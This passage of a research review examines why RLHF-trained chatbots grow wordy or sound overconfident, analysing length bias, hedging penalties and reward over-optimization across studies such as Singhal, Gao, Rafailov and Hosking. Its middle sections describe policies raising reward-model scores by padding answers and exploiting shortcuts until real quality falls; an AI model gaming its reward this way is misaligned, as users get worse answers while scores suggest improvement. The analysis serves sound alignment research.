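Raters on Prolific chose the longer version in only a third of the pairs, while participants in PRISM and voters in Chatbot Arena favoured longer answers. This is most likely because the extra words were of different kinds. The longer answers in PRISM usually came from a model that had written more about the question, whereas those on Prolific came from an instruction to add words and change nothing else, which mostly produces padding.

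GPT-4o did not always follow that instruction. In the printed example, the original sentence says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds a few details, including a daily minimum of 30 minutes, but it also uses jargon such as "muscular fortification" and hedges the claim with "may experience". Raters who rejected the longer version may have objected to any of these changes.

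Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, separate two things that can change when an answer gets longer. They assume that

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability covers what makes an answer acceptable at any length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, estimated with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much the answer adds to the question. On this view, length matters only because longer answers usually contain more information.

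In Hu and colleagues' main tests, GPT-4 wrote answers under various instructions and judged them against its ordinary answers. The researchers first varied desirability while keeping the estimated information roughly constant. In one condition, they repeated the ordinary answer three times. The tripled answer lost more often than it won, though it should have won if GPT-4 rewarded length itself. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, as did illogical and self-contradictory ones.

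They then asked for concise or detailed answers, without any instruction about quality. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the detailed answer over the ordinary one 65.8% of the time and the concise answer over the ordinary one 16.0% of the time. Human evaluators gave similar results, choosing the detailed answer 61.6% of the time and the concise answer 10.8% of the time, which was less often than GPT-4 chose it.

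Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with reference answers in the same 200-word band as the answer being tested. Among the human evaluators, the detailed answers' win rate fell to 56.0%, and the concise answers' rose to 29.6%. Both distances from 50% roughly halved, so about half of the original effect depended on differences in length and any information that came with them. The rest could come from better content at a similar length, or from the remaining differences in length within a band.

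The theory is hard to refute because Hu and colleagues define desirability as the probability that the judge accepts an answer. If an answer with the same entropy loses, they can always attribute the loss to lower desirability. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the information is true or whether anyone wanted it. But the experiments are useful without the theory, because they show that adding detail and repeating text have opposite effects on the judge. People can consistently want more detail and dislike padding, so the results from PRISM and Prolific are compatible.

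This also changes how to read some of the evidence against reward models. Hu and colleagues report that common reward models scored detailed answers highest on average, ordinary ones next, and concise ones lowest. They call this length bias, but their human evaluators ranked the three kinds in the same order.

### Newer reward models can penalize length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a solution can be longer without being more correct. Each problem had a short correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length and a longer correct one, averaging 171, 184 and 477 words respectively. A reward model without length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is short or long.

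None of the five did. The oldest, which OpenAssistant built on a language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the solutions were short but usually chose the correct one once it was long. Several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers had curated against verbosity. They tested the models against correct answers and did not ask raters, so the test doesn't show whose preference the models depart from. It does show that length bias can go in either direction, depending on how developers prepare the data.

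The same models can still score longer answers higher elsewhere. On a general benchmark, the correlation between score and length was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for a newer Llama-based model. These correlations mix different prompts, some of which need longer answers than others. When Fein and colleagues drew 64 answers to the same prompt, the absolute correlation averaged only 0.10 across the five models. Comparing answers to the same prompt is much closer to how a policy is trained, so this result suggests that length alone has only a small effect on recent reward models' scores for ordinary requests.

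Fein and colleagues also removed much of the length effect without retraining. They took the average difference between a model's internal activations for long and short solutions, then subtracted that component before the model computed its score. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation with length on the general benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The method worked for length and expressed uncertainty but not for sycophancy, where it also reduced agreement with users who were right. Length therefore seems to be fairly separate from other signals in these models, while agreement with the user seems to be mixed with signals useful for judging correctness.

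Fein and colleagues compared answers beginning "The answer is" with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Contrary to reward models' reputation for favouring hedging, all five models tended to score the direct version higher, even when the answer was wrong. When only the correct answer had the uncertain wording, the models' accuracy in choosing it over an incorrect answer fell by 22.6% on average. A preference for length would have favoured the uncertain version, which is longer. The test used short factual and mathematical questions and one fixed phrase, and again no raters judged the pairs.

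### Reward models trained on people's own choices

The Skywork labels don't show what a reward model learns when all its labels come from people. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 copies of a reward model on PRISM and another 25 on Community Alignment, a dataset in which people chose the best of four answers from one model. They left a different group of participants out of each copy's training data. For every pair of answers, they could then compare how often the copies trained on that pair predicted the person's choice with how often the other copies did. A large difference means the reward model had to memorize the choice, because what it learned from other people did not predict it.

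On PRISM, the strongest predictor of success was which models had written the two answers. The reward model's input didn't include their names, but it could recognize their styles, and it did much worse on new pairs in which a usually less popular model had won. This is only partly a shortcut, because some of the 21 models in PRISM did answer better than others, and the reward models ranked them much as the participants did. Fein and colleagues found a related effect in their five reward models, whose scores correlated with how typical an answer was of particular language models. The correlations averaged around 0.1 and reached 0.4 for some models.

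Length and complexity influenced the reward models' predictions more than twice as much for new pairs as for pairs they had already seen. The models could usually predict people's preference for a longer or more complex answer without having seen the pair, but they had to memorize the cases in which people preferred the shorter one. Similarly, they predicted that people would prefer answers that did what the user asked, and had to memorize the cases in which someone preferred a refusal. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models overgeneralize simple features that correlate with human preference.

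This is better evidence of a length shortcut than the Skywork results, since the labels are people's own choices. But it doesn't show that the reward models exaggerate those choices. If people prefer the longer answer 60% of the time and nothing else in the pair helps predict their choice, a model that has learned the average preference correctly should still pick the longer answer every time, and it will be wrong whenever someone prefers the shorter one. To show exaggeration, Verhoeven and colleagues would have to compare the size of the score gap with how often people choose the longer answer. Their complexity measure also counts named entities, so it captures some content as well as length.

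The reward models predicted only 63% of the choices in unseen PRISM pairs. They were small, with 1 billion parameters, though versions with 3 billion gave similar results. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained them for longer than was best for accuracy, to study memorization, and they describe their findings as associations rather than causes. A larger reward model with more data might learn to predict when people want a short answer, and so rely less on length.

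## Why answers grow longer during training

Policy training can amplify even a weak preference for length in a reward model enough to make a chatbot wordy. Under simple assumptions, the formula for the optimal policy shows how much the preference is amplified.

### From a mild preference to a large shift

Suppose that the lengths of a policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution before training. Let z be an answer's length in standard deviations above the average, and suppose for now that the reward depends only on length:

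r = w·z.

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater with this preference chooses an answer one standard deviation longer with probability σ(w). The optimal policy multiplies the starting density of each length, which is proportional to exp(−z²/2), by exp(wz/β). Completing the square gives

exp(−z²/2)·exp(wz/β) ∝ exp(−(z − w/β)²/2).

This is the original bell curve shifted up by w/β standard deviations. Its spread stays the same, so answers get longer across the whole distribution, rather than a few becoming extremely long.

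| Raters choose the answer one standard deviation longer | Slope w | Shift at β = 1 | Shift at β = 0.1 | KL divergence at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of the time | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 8.2 |

If the starting answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, the 55% preference raises the average to about 300 words at β = 0.1, and the 60% preference raises it to about 400. A 300-word answer is longer than 98% of the starting answers. Chatbot Arena voters gave length a weight of about 0.25, which is between the last two rows. But that weight applies to differences between two models' answers, which probably vary more in length than one model's answers to one prompt, so the comparable slope is likely smaller.

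The last column gives the KL divergence needed for each shift, which is half the square of the shift. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that a policy at KL divergence K from its starting point can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations. The same argument works for length, and the shifts in the table reach that limit exactly. Keeping the KL divergence below 2 therefore keeps the growth in average length below two standard deviations, whichever reward model is used.

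Real rewards depend on more than length. Let q be the quality of an answer, also in standard deviations, with weight v in the reward, and let c be its correlation with length among the policy's own answers. If q and z are jointly normal, the average length moves by

(w + v·c)/β.

Length can therefore grow even if the reward model has no length bias (w = 0), as long as the policy's better answers tend to be longer. So growth in length is not by itself evidence of a biased reward, and in this case raters would be happy with the result.

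Best-of-n selection amplifies length differently, because it uses only the ranking of the scores. If the reward depends only on length, the best of 16 answers is the longest, which is 1.8 standard deviations above average whether w is 0.2 or 20. If other features also affect the score, the expected growth in standard deviations is roughly 1.8 times the correlation between score and length. Fein and colleagues' average correlation of 0.10 among answers to the same prompt would give growth of 0.2 standard deviations, while an older reward model's correlation of 0.72 would give 1.3.

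### Amplified, exaggerated or extrapolated

Training can amplify raters' preference for length even when the reward model learns that preference correctly. If the raters' slope is 0.20 and the reward model learns exactly 0.20, training at β = 0.1 makes the average answer two standard deviations longer. Raters would choose it over an average answer from the starting model about 60% of the time, since σ(0.20 × 2) ≈ 0.60. Few people would guess that large an increase from a 55% preference for answers one standard deviation longer.

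A reward model can also exaggerate the slope. If raters choose the longer answer only 52% of the time but the reward model's scores imply 55%, the average length moves by 2.0 standard deviations instead of 0.8. Raters would then choose the resulting answer over the starting model's average answer 54% of the time, less than the 60% the scores imply. If raters dislike the added text, as the workers on Prolific disliked padding, the growth makes answers worse from the start.

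Even a slope that is correct for the answers raters saw may be wrong for longer ones. Suppose a rater's liking for length is 0.2z − 0.05z², which rises until z = 2 and then falls. A reward model that learned from answers of nearly average length could easily fit the straight line 0.2z instead. At β = 0.1, training on the correct curve would make answers one standard deviation longer, while training on the line would make them two longer. At β = 0.04, the shifts would be 1.4 and 5 standard deviations. This last shift is over-optimization in the strict sense, because the rater would like an answer at z = 5 less than an average answer from before training, even though the reward model gives it a much higher score.

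To fix the last problem, raters would have to judge the long answers that the policy writes after training, since more comparisons of typical answers wouldn't help. Their judgments would also show whether they still like answers that long.

### Length growth on three datasets

Singhal and colleagues made the first detailed study of this growth, which earlier researchers had noticed but mostly dismissed as an artifact of PPO. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three datasets whose labels came from different sources. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the labels came from upvotes on answers to technical questions. In RLCD, a language model wrote answers under prompts designed to make them better or worse, and the prompt, not a rater, determined the label.

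| Dataset | Labels | Longer answer preferred in the data | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain within length groups | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% |
| Stack | Upvotes | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% |
| RLCD | Prompts | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% |

To calculate how much of the reward gain occurred among answers of similar length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide. They then averaged the rise in reward within each group, weighting the groups by their number of answers. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so the policy made nearly all of its gain by writing longer answers.

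The 98% of the WebGPT gain attributed to length is not necessarily padding, since longer answers may also contain more information. The figure is also uncertain because the policy's answers before and after training had little overlap in length. When Singhal and colleagues kept the policy closer to its starting point, the overlap increased and the share of the gain not explained by length rose from 2% to 15%. On Stack, where that share was 53%, the figure may overstate how much the policy improved apart from length, because its answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

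Because of the length limit, some of the growth also doesn't show in the averages. The evaluation cut answers off at 256 tokens, so an average of 257 on Stack means that almost every answer reached the limit. During WebGPT training the limit was 156 tokens, yet the trained policy averaged 230 in the evaluation. It may have learned to keep writing until it reached whatever limit was set, in which case its final length partly reflects the evaluation limit.

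Singhal and colleagues got their win rates from AlpacaFarm, a set of simulated annotators built on OpenAI language models, which judged answers to 500 prompts per dataset. They caution that these annotators may themselves favour longer answers. People supplied the WebGPT training labels, but no person judged whether the longer answers were better.

Still, the win rates suggest that the reward models overestimated the improvement. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gain of 0.82 means the new answer should win about 69% of the time, and the gains of 0.89 on Stack and 0.94 on RLCD correspond to about 71% and 72%. The simulated annotators chose the new answers 58%, 58% and 63% of the time, respectively. An exaggerated slope or extrapolation would produce such a shortfall, but so would any other overconfidence in the reward model, or different preferences between the simulated annotators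 and whoever supplied the labels.

#### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|.

A reward calculated from length alone, without any rater or reward model, rises until an answer reaches the target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, and falls beyond that. Policies trained on this formula won 56% of comparisons with the starting model on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned rewards won 58%, 58% and 63%. With 500 prompts, sampling error alone is about two percentage points, so these results don't distinguish the two rewards.

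The WebGPT results don't fit the idea that the simulated annotators simply favor long answers. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. When trained without the KL penalty, it averaged 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, which the starting model would rarely write, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by describing more. If they are right, even a crude reward for length can lead to more informative answers. However, they did not directly measure how informative the answers were, and on Stack the longest of eight answers did about as well as the trained policies.

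Other WebGPT results suggest that much of the growth did not improve the answers. When Singhal and colleagues rescaled the reward during training, the average answer had 128 tokens, compared with 230 under standard training. Simulated annotators preferred the shorter answers 49% of the time, so the extra hundred or so tokens had no detectable benefit. Leaving long outputs out of the policy updates gave similar results, with answers averaging 127 tokens and preferred 48% of the time.

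#### Does a stronger KL penalty reduce the growth?

Singhal and colleagues also tripled the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. By the formula above, this should cut the growth to a third.

| Dataset | Growth at 0.04 | Growth at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 130 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Stack | 54 tokens | 47 tokens |
| RLCD | 35 tokens | 38 tokens |

WebGPT answers grew much less, but RLCD answers grew slightly more. The length limit could explain the small change on Stack. For RLCD, the most likely explanation is that training ended after roughly 150 to 200 steps, well before the policy reached the optimum. Early in training, growth may depend less on the eventual balance between reward and penalty than on how easily the policy can raise its reward by writing longer answers.

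PPO doesn't lengthen answers under every reward. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on Anthropic's data about which answers are less harmful. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it did not make answers longer. So the growth on the other datasets depended on which answers the reward model scored highly, and is hard to attribute to PPO alone.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the opposite correlation with a reward model trained on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data. They scored 4,000 answers from a model before reinforcement learning, and longer answers generally scored higher. They say this contradicts human intent, but their causal account allows that annotators may lean toward longer answers, which they describe as expected, so the correlation is compatible with both views.

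### Changing what the reward model learns

Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the reward model's training data. The first used the length-balanced pairs described earlier. The second added pairs that ranked the rejected answer to a question above a preferred answer to a different question, to train the reward model to favor answers that address the question. The third used only pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

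Each cell below gives the accuracy on held-out labels, then the correlation between score and length across eight new answers to the same prompt.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Augmented | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| Unsure pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

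On WebGPT, balancing the data by length removed the reward model's preference for longer answers and almost all of its accuracy above chance. Some loss would be expected if people really preferred longer answers. But always choosing the longer answer is right only 55.7% of the time, 5.7 points better than chance, and balancing lowered accuracy by 8.9 points. Lost data probably doesn't explain the other 3.2 points, because balancing would remove only about 11% of the pairs if longer answers were favored at every size of length difference. The reward model seems to have learned little from these labels that still helped once length was balanced.

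Augmentation is better evidence that the reward model used length as a shortcut. It halved the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT without reducing accuracy, so the original model had relied on length more than was necessary to predict people's choices. The remaining correlation of 0.35 could still reflect a real preference for length, or content that tends to appear in longer answers.

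The balanced RLCD model still had a correlation of 0.62, even though longer answers did not win more often in its training data. Singhal and colleagues conclude that the bias is harder to eliminate for RLCD. One possible reason is that the "better" prompts produced more detailed answers. A reward model could learn to reward detail from balanced pairs, then score the policy's longer answers higher whenever they contain more of it. This effect would be the v·c term in the formula above and would not necessarily be a mistake.

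Policies trained on these rewards didn't always write shorter answers when the correlation between length and reward fell. On WebGPT, answers from the policy trained with the augmented reward averaged 139 tokens, compared with 230 for the standard policy, and won 49% of comparisons against the standard policy's answers. On RLCD, the augmented reward led to longer answers, averaging 112 tokens compared with 94, and they won 44%. Part of the explanation may be that the correlation falls whenever other features add variation to the scores, even if each extra token raises the score as much as before. The shift in the formula depends on how much extra length raises the score, so a lower correlation doesn't guarantee shorter answers.

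The most encouraging result came from Stack, where the policy trained on the balanced reward wrote answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 before training and 257 after standard training. The simulated annotators preferred its answers to those of the standard policy in 57% of comparisons. At least on this dataset, the reward model could learn something useful other than length, and the policy could improve without writing more.

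#### The easy pairs

To find out why reward models come to favour longer answers, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five passes over the data. For each pair, they measured the gap between the scores of the answer preferred by people or upvotes and the rejected one, averaged over the later passes. The gap stayed close to zero for most pairs, so the reward models learned little from them. The preferred answer was usually the longer one when the reward model scored it much higher than the rejected answer, and the shorter one when the model scored it much lower. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

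From this pattern, they suggest that a few easy pairs dominate training. However, training only on the unsure pairs lowered the WebGPT correlation only from 0.72 to 0.67, so the easy pairs can't be the whole cause. As with the reward models trained on PRISM, the mistakes on shorter answers could also come from a correctly learned average preference.

Increasing the reward model's size from 7 to 13 billion parameters also improved accuracy only slightly. Both sizes are small by current standards, and the experiments date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how much recent reward models depend on length.

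### When a higher score means a worse answer

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization in 2022 without collecting new human judgments. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized policies against the small models, and checked the results with the large one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

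best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score rises at first, because the small reward model is mostly right about which answers are better, and later falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. A KL penalty did not produce a better gold score at the same KL divergence, so it worked much like stopping the training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

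The extrapolation example above gives the same kind of curve. When a policy follows the straight line 0.2z and the rater's liking is 0.2z − 0.05z², the average liking changes by d(0.28 − 0.10·d), which peaks when answers are two standard deviations longer than at the start. A reward model can therefore produce a rise and fall just by being right about typical lengths and wrong about extreme ones. This doesn't mean that length caused the decline Gao and colleagues measured, since many other features could have the same effect.

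Gao and colleagues use length as an example of both extrapolation and a shortcut. They mention that policies in other InstructGPT experiments wrote very long answers when a short one would have been preferable. But their curves plot the gold score and not length, so they don't show how much of the decline in that score came from wordiness.

The experiment used a gold reward model in place of human raters, so it provides limited evidence about what raters prefer. The gold model had learned from human choices, and any length bias it picked up counts as true quality in these curves. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between labels and what people actually want is another source of over-optimization, which their method can't detect.

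Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in September 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and going from 600 to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fits almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The labels again came from a model. If labellers consistently preferred padded answers, more of their labels would only teach the reward model that preference more precisely.

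#### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can also over-optimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, each with seven settings of β, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties (low β), it often peaked after the policy had seen only a quarter of the data.

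Rafailov and colleagues then tested how well an answer's length predicts DPO's implicit reward, which is the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become. Length explained more of the reward in the smallest of the three models, and when the policy stayed close to its starting point. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity, or little freedom to move, relies on simple features. If so, length becomes important early, before quality declines. That would contradict the popular account, in which a policy becomes wordy only after too much optimization. But the test doesn't measure how much longer the answers became, and a policy that has barely moved may have added few words.

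Rafailov and colleagues also used a length-corrected version of DPO. It still over-optimized, and at low KL divergence it did worse than standard DPO. Length is therefore only one of the features a policy can exploit.

Singhal and colleagues also tried DPO on their three datasets. Answers grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. All three increases were smaller than with PPO, although the researchers didn't match the two methods for how far the policy moved from its starting point.

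#### More candidates, fewer correct answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) shows over-optimization without any policy training. The experiments used best-of-n selection, in which an OpenAssistant reward model picked the highest-scoring of up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so no rater's taste or judging model's bias could affect it.

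The evidence that length was responsible is much weaker. Yu and colleagues show one long, wrong solution that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000, and one short, correct solution to another problem that it ranked 976th. They conclude that reward models can confuse verbosity with quality. But the long solution also ignored the required answer format, and two examples can't show what caused the average result. The experiment establishes that the highest-scoring answers were wrong more often when there were more candidates, but not that they were longer.

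### Length effects in the loss itself

Some of the growth might come from how the training algorithm adds up its terms. For each preference pair, DPO increases the margin

m = β·[Σ log(π/π_ref) over the preferred answer − Σ log(π/π_ref) over the rejected answer].

Each sum has one term per token, so a longer answer contributes more terms. If a preferred answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02, then with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × (4 − 2) = 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a 55% preference. The loss falls even though the policy has learned nothing that distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one.

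The effect can also go the other way. If training has lowered every token's log-probability by 0.02, the same pair has a margin of −0.2. Rafailov and colleagues note that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers often fall during DPO, so this case is not unusual. The sums make DPO sensitive to length but don't by themselves favour longer answers.

The sums also belong in the formula, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If longer answers won exactly as often as they lost, the extra terms would tend to cancel across the dataset, so DPO probably needs an imbalance in the data before it lengthens answers. According to Rafailov and colleagues, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly found that DPO amplifies the verbosity bias in preference datasets, and that answers keep getting longer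 after they stop improving.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes more of the growth in length to the algorithm. It gives a proof that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length, and a modified loss that shortened answers by 10–40% while improving performance. This is good evidence that ordinary DPO made answers longer than they needed to be. It doesn't show whether the loss or the data was responsible, because a loss that gives less weight to length also weakens the effect of any preference for length in the training pairs.

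GRPO's division of each answer's loss by its length is a clearer flaw, because it can change the length of answers without any help from raters or a reward model. The gradients of an answer's tokens add up to the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability. Ignoring the limits that GRPO places on each update, dividing by length is therefore equivalent to training on a different reward:

effective reward = (reward − group average)/length.

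The policy can therefore raise its effective reward by making wrong answers longer and correct answers shorter.

Under the formula, these incentives largely offset each other in the overall average. If 20% of a group's answers are correct, each correct answer is 0.8 above the group average and each wrong one is 0.2 below it. Wrong answers outnumber correct ones four to one, but each correct answer counts four times as much. When correct and wrong answers have similar lengths, the pressure to shorten correct answers therefore about equals the pressure to lengthen wrong ones. The flaw should make wrong answers longer and correct ones shorter, a change that may not be visible in the average length.

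## Expressed uncertainty in reward models, raters and guidelines

Reward models usually give a lower score to an answer that contains "I'm not sure", and raters tend to prefer an assertive tone. Most of the evidence on expressed uncertainty thus contradicts the common view that hedging, like length, is rewarded. The best-known support for that view comes from the InstructGPT paper, where Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own guidelines had taught the model to hedge.

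### The instruction to reward humility

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the hedging only partly to the instruction to reward epistemic humility. They noticed the hedging while using the model and illustrated it with a hand-picked example, the cannonball question. They did not compare labels collected with and without the instruction, and they write that the effect of different instructions on raters and models needs more study.

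The excerpt from the guidelines in the paper doesn't mention epistemic humility. It covers the final evaluations, and the guidelines changed over the project, so raters may have read something different when they labelled the training data. One example in the excerpt goes against hedging. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the false premise instead of saying "It's not totally clear".

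In another experiment, Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on data from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the other raters with 69.6% accuracy, so the raters largely shared whatever preferences the models learned. But all the raters worked under OpenAI's guidelines, so any shared liking for hedged answers could come from the guidelines or from common taste.

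The hedging may also predate the reward model. Raters wrote example answers as well as ranking the model's answers, and OpenAI trained the model on the examples first. The guidelines applied to both tasks. If the instruction led raters to write humble examples, the model would have learned to hedge by imitating them, and reinforcement learning might have added little.

Ouyang and colleagues describe a model that hedges by listing several answers to a simple question instead of giving the clear one. This is also closer to vagueness than to expressed uncertainty. "I think the pumpkin would explode" would have been humble and still answered the question.

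### A large penalty from a small difference in labels

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models in *Relying on the Unreliable* to see what reinforcement learning adds. One had no fine-tuning, one was fine-tuned on examples, and one was trained with RLHF. They gave the models multiple-choice exam questions and often asked them to state how certain they were. The first two models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the RLHF model did the reverse. Llama 2's chat models differed from its base models in the same way, although the chat models' training included both fine-tuning and RLHF. If OpenAI's raters were still rewarding humility by then, their preference did not make the model sound less certain, at least when asked to state its certainty.

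Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in an OpenAssistant reward model. It was built on DeBERTa, like the oldest of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested. They used it to score replies to 183 questions about capital cities, using 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain it's" scored 0.82, and expressions of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" scored −1.86.

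Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 between plain and uncertain replies means that a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. Much of this gap may not be due to uncertainty, because plain replies also scored 3.2 points above replies that expressed certainty. The reward model seems to give lower scores to answers to simple questions when they include any comment on confidence. Certain and uncertain replies both contain such a comment, so the gap of 2.7 between them is a better estimate of the penalty for uncertainty, and it still implies a 94% preference for the certain reply. A preference for longer answers can't explain the result, since the plain replies were the shortest.

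The difference in the raters' choices is tiny. Zhou and colleagues found expressions of uncertainty in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones in the four datasets used to train this reward model. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. In direct comparisons, texts with expressions of uncertainty won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with expressions of certainty. If the 9% is in percentage points, the uncertain texts won about 45.5% of the time against plain texts, which would fit a score gap of 0.18. If it is a relative difference, the gap should be about half that. The reward model's gap is 5.9, more than 30 times the larger estimate.

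The two measurements don't establish that training exaggerated a slight preference thirtyfold, because they involve very different texts. The datasets contain summaries and long answers, where one "possibly" is a small part of the text and may be justified. The replies about capitals contained little besides the expression of uncertainty. Raters asked to judge "I'm not sure, maybe it's" might penalize it as heavily as the reward model does. One of the four datasets also has "Synthetic" in its title, so some of the labels may not come from people.

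#### Uncertain answers are often worse answers

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty. But raters could produce the same labels by judging only correctness, because uncertain answers are more often wrong. On the exam questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and answers that expressed uncertainty were right 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

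Suppose that a rater compares one answer of each kind, that their chances of being right are independent, and that the rater ignores the wording. The certain answer is the only right one in 0.53 × 0.68, or 36%, of such pairs, and the uncertain answer is the only right one in 0.47 × 0.32, or 15%. If the rater picks the right answer 70% of the time in these pairs and chooses at random in the rest, the uncertain answer wins

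0.5 + 0.2 × (0.15 − 0.36) ≈ 46%

of all comparisons. It therefore wins about 8 percentage points less often than the certain answer, which is about the difference in the labels. The exam answers came from other models and many of the labelled texts are summaries, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the calculation shows that the labels don't require any dislike of uncertainty.

The reward model seems to penalize the words themselves. The replies it scored were openings such as "I think it's", so none was more correct than another. If raters rejected uncertain answers mainly for being wrong, the reward model has learned a shortcut by treating a sign of poor answers as a fault in itself. If raters also disliked the words, it has learned a real preference, though perhaps too strongly. The preference for direct answers that Fein and colleagues found fits both explanations. Choosing between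 them requires raters to judge pairs of answers that differ only in the expression of uncertainty.

### Confident answers look more accurate

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in several styles. Hidden instructions told the models to sound uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, for the cautious style, and authoritative and persuasive for the assertive style. Workers on Prolific checked the answers for errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. With refusals excluded, the workers and the researchers reported factual errors at very different rates.

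| Style | Answers in which raters reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones. The researchers, however, found about half as many errors in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. In assertive answers, raters reported errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers did. The tone therefore seems to have misled raters about accuracy, and a reward model trained on their judgments would learn to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy.

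The comparison among the researchers' own figures is less reliable. They checked 300 answers for each type of error, or about 60 per style if divided evenly, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. They also knew what they were testing, and they describe their annotations as not strictly unbiased. But the raters would still be mistaken if all the styles had the same true error rate, because they found three times as many errors in one of them.

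The guidelines did not prevent this, although they told raters to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Raters earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. That left little time to look anything up, which makes the ratings closer to quick impressions than to considered preferences.

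Raters also had trouble separating accuracy from their general impression of an answer. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to a different question, the raters scored it as less factual as well as less relevant, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. They might likewise have thought a cautious answer contained more errors if it made a poor first impression.

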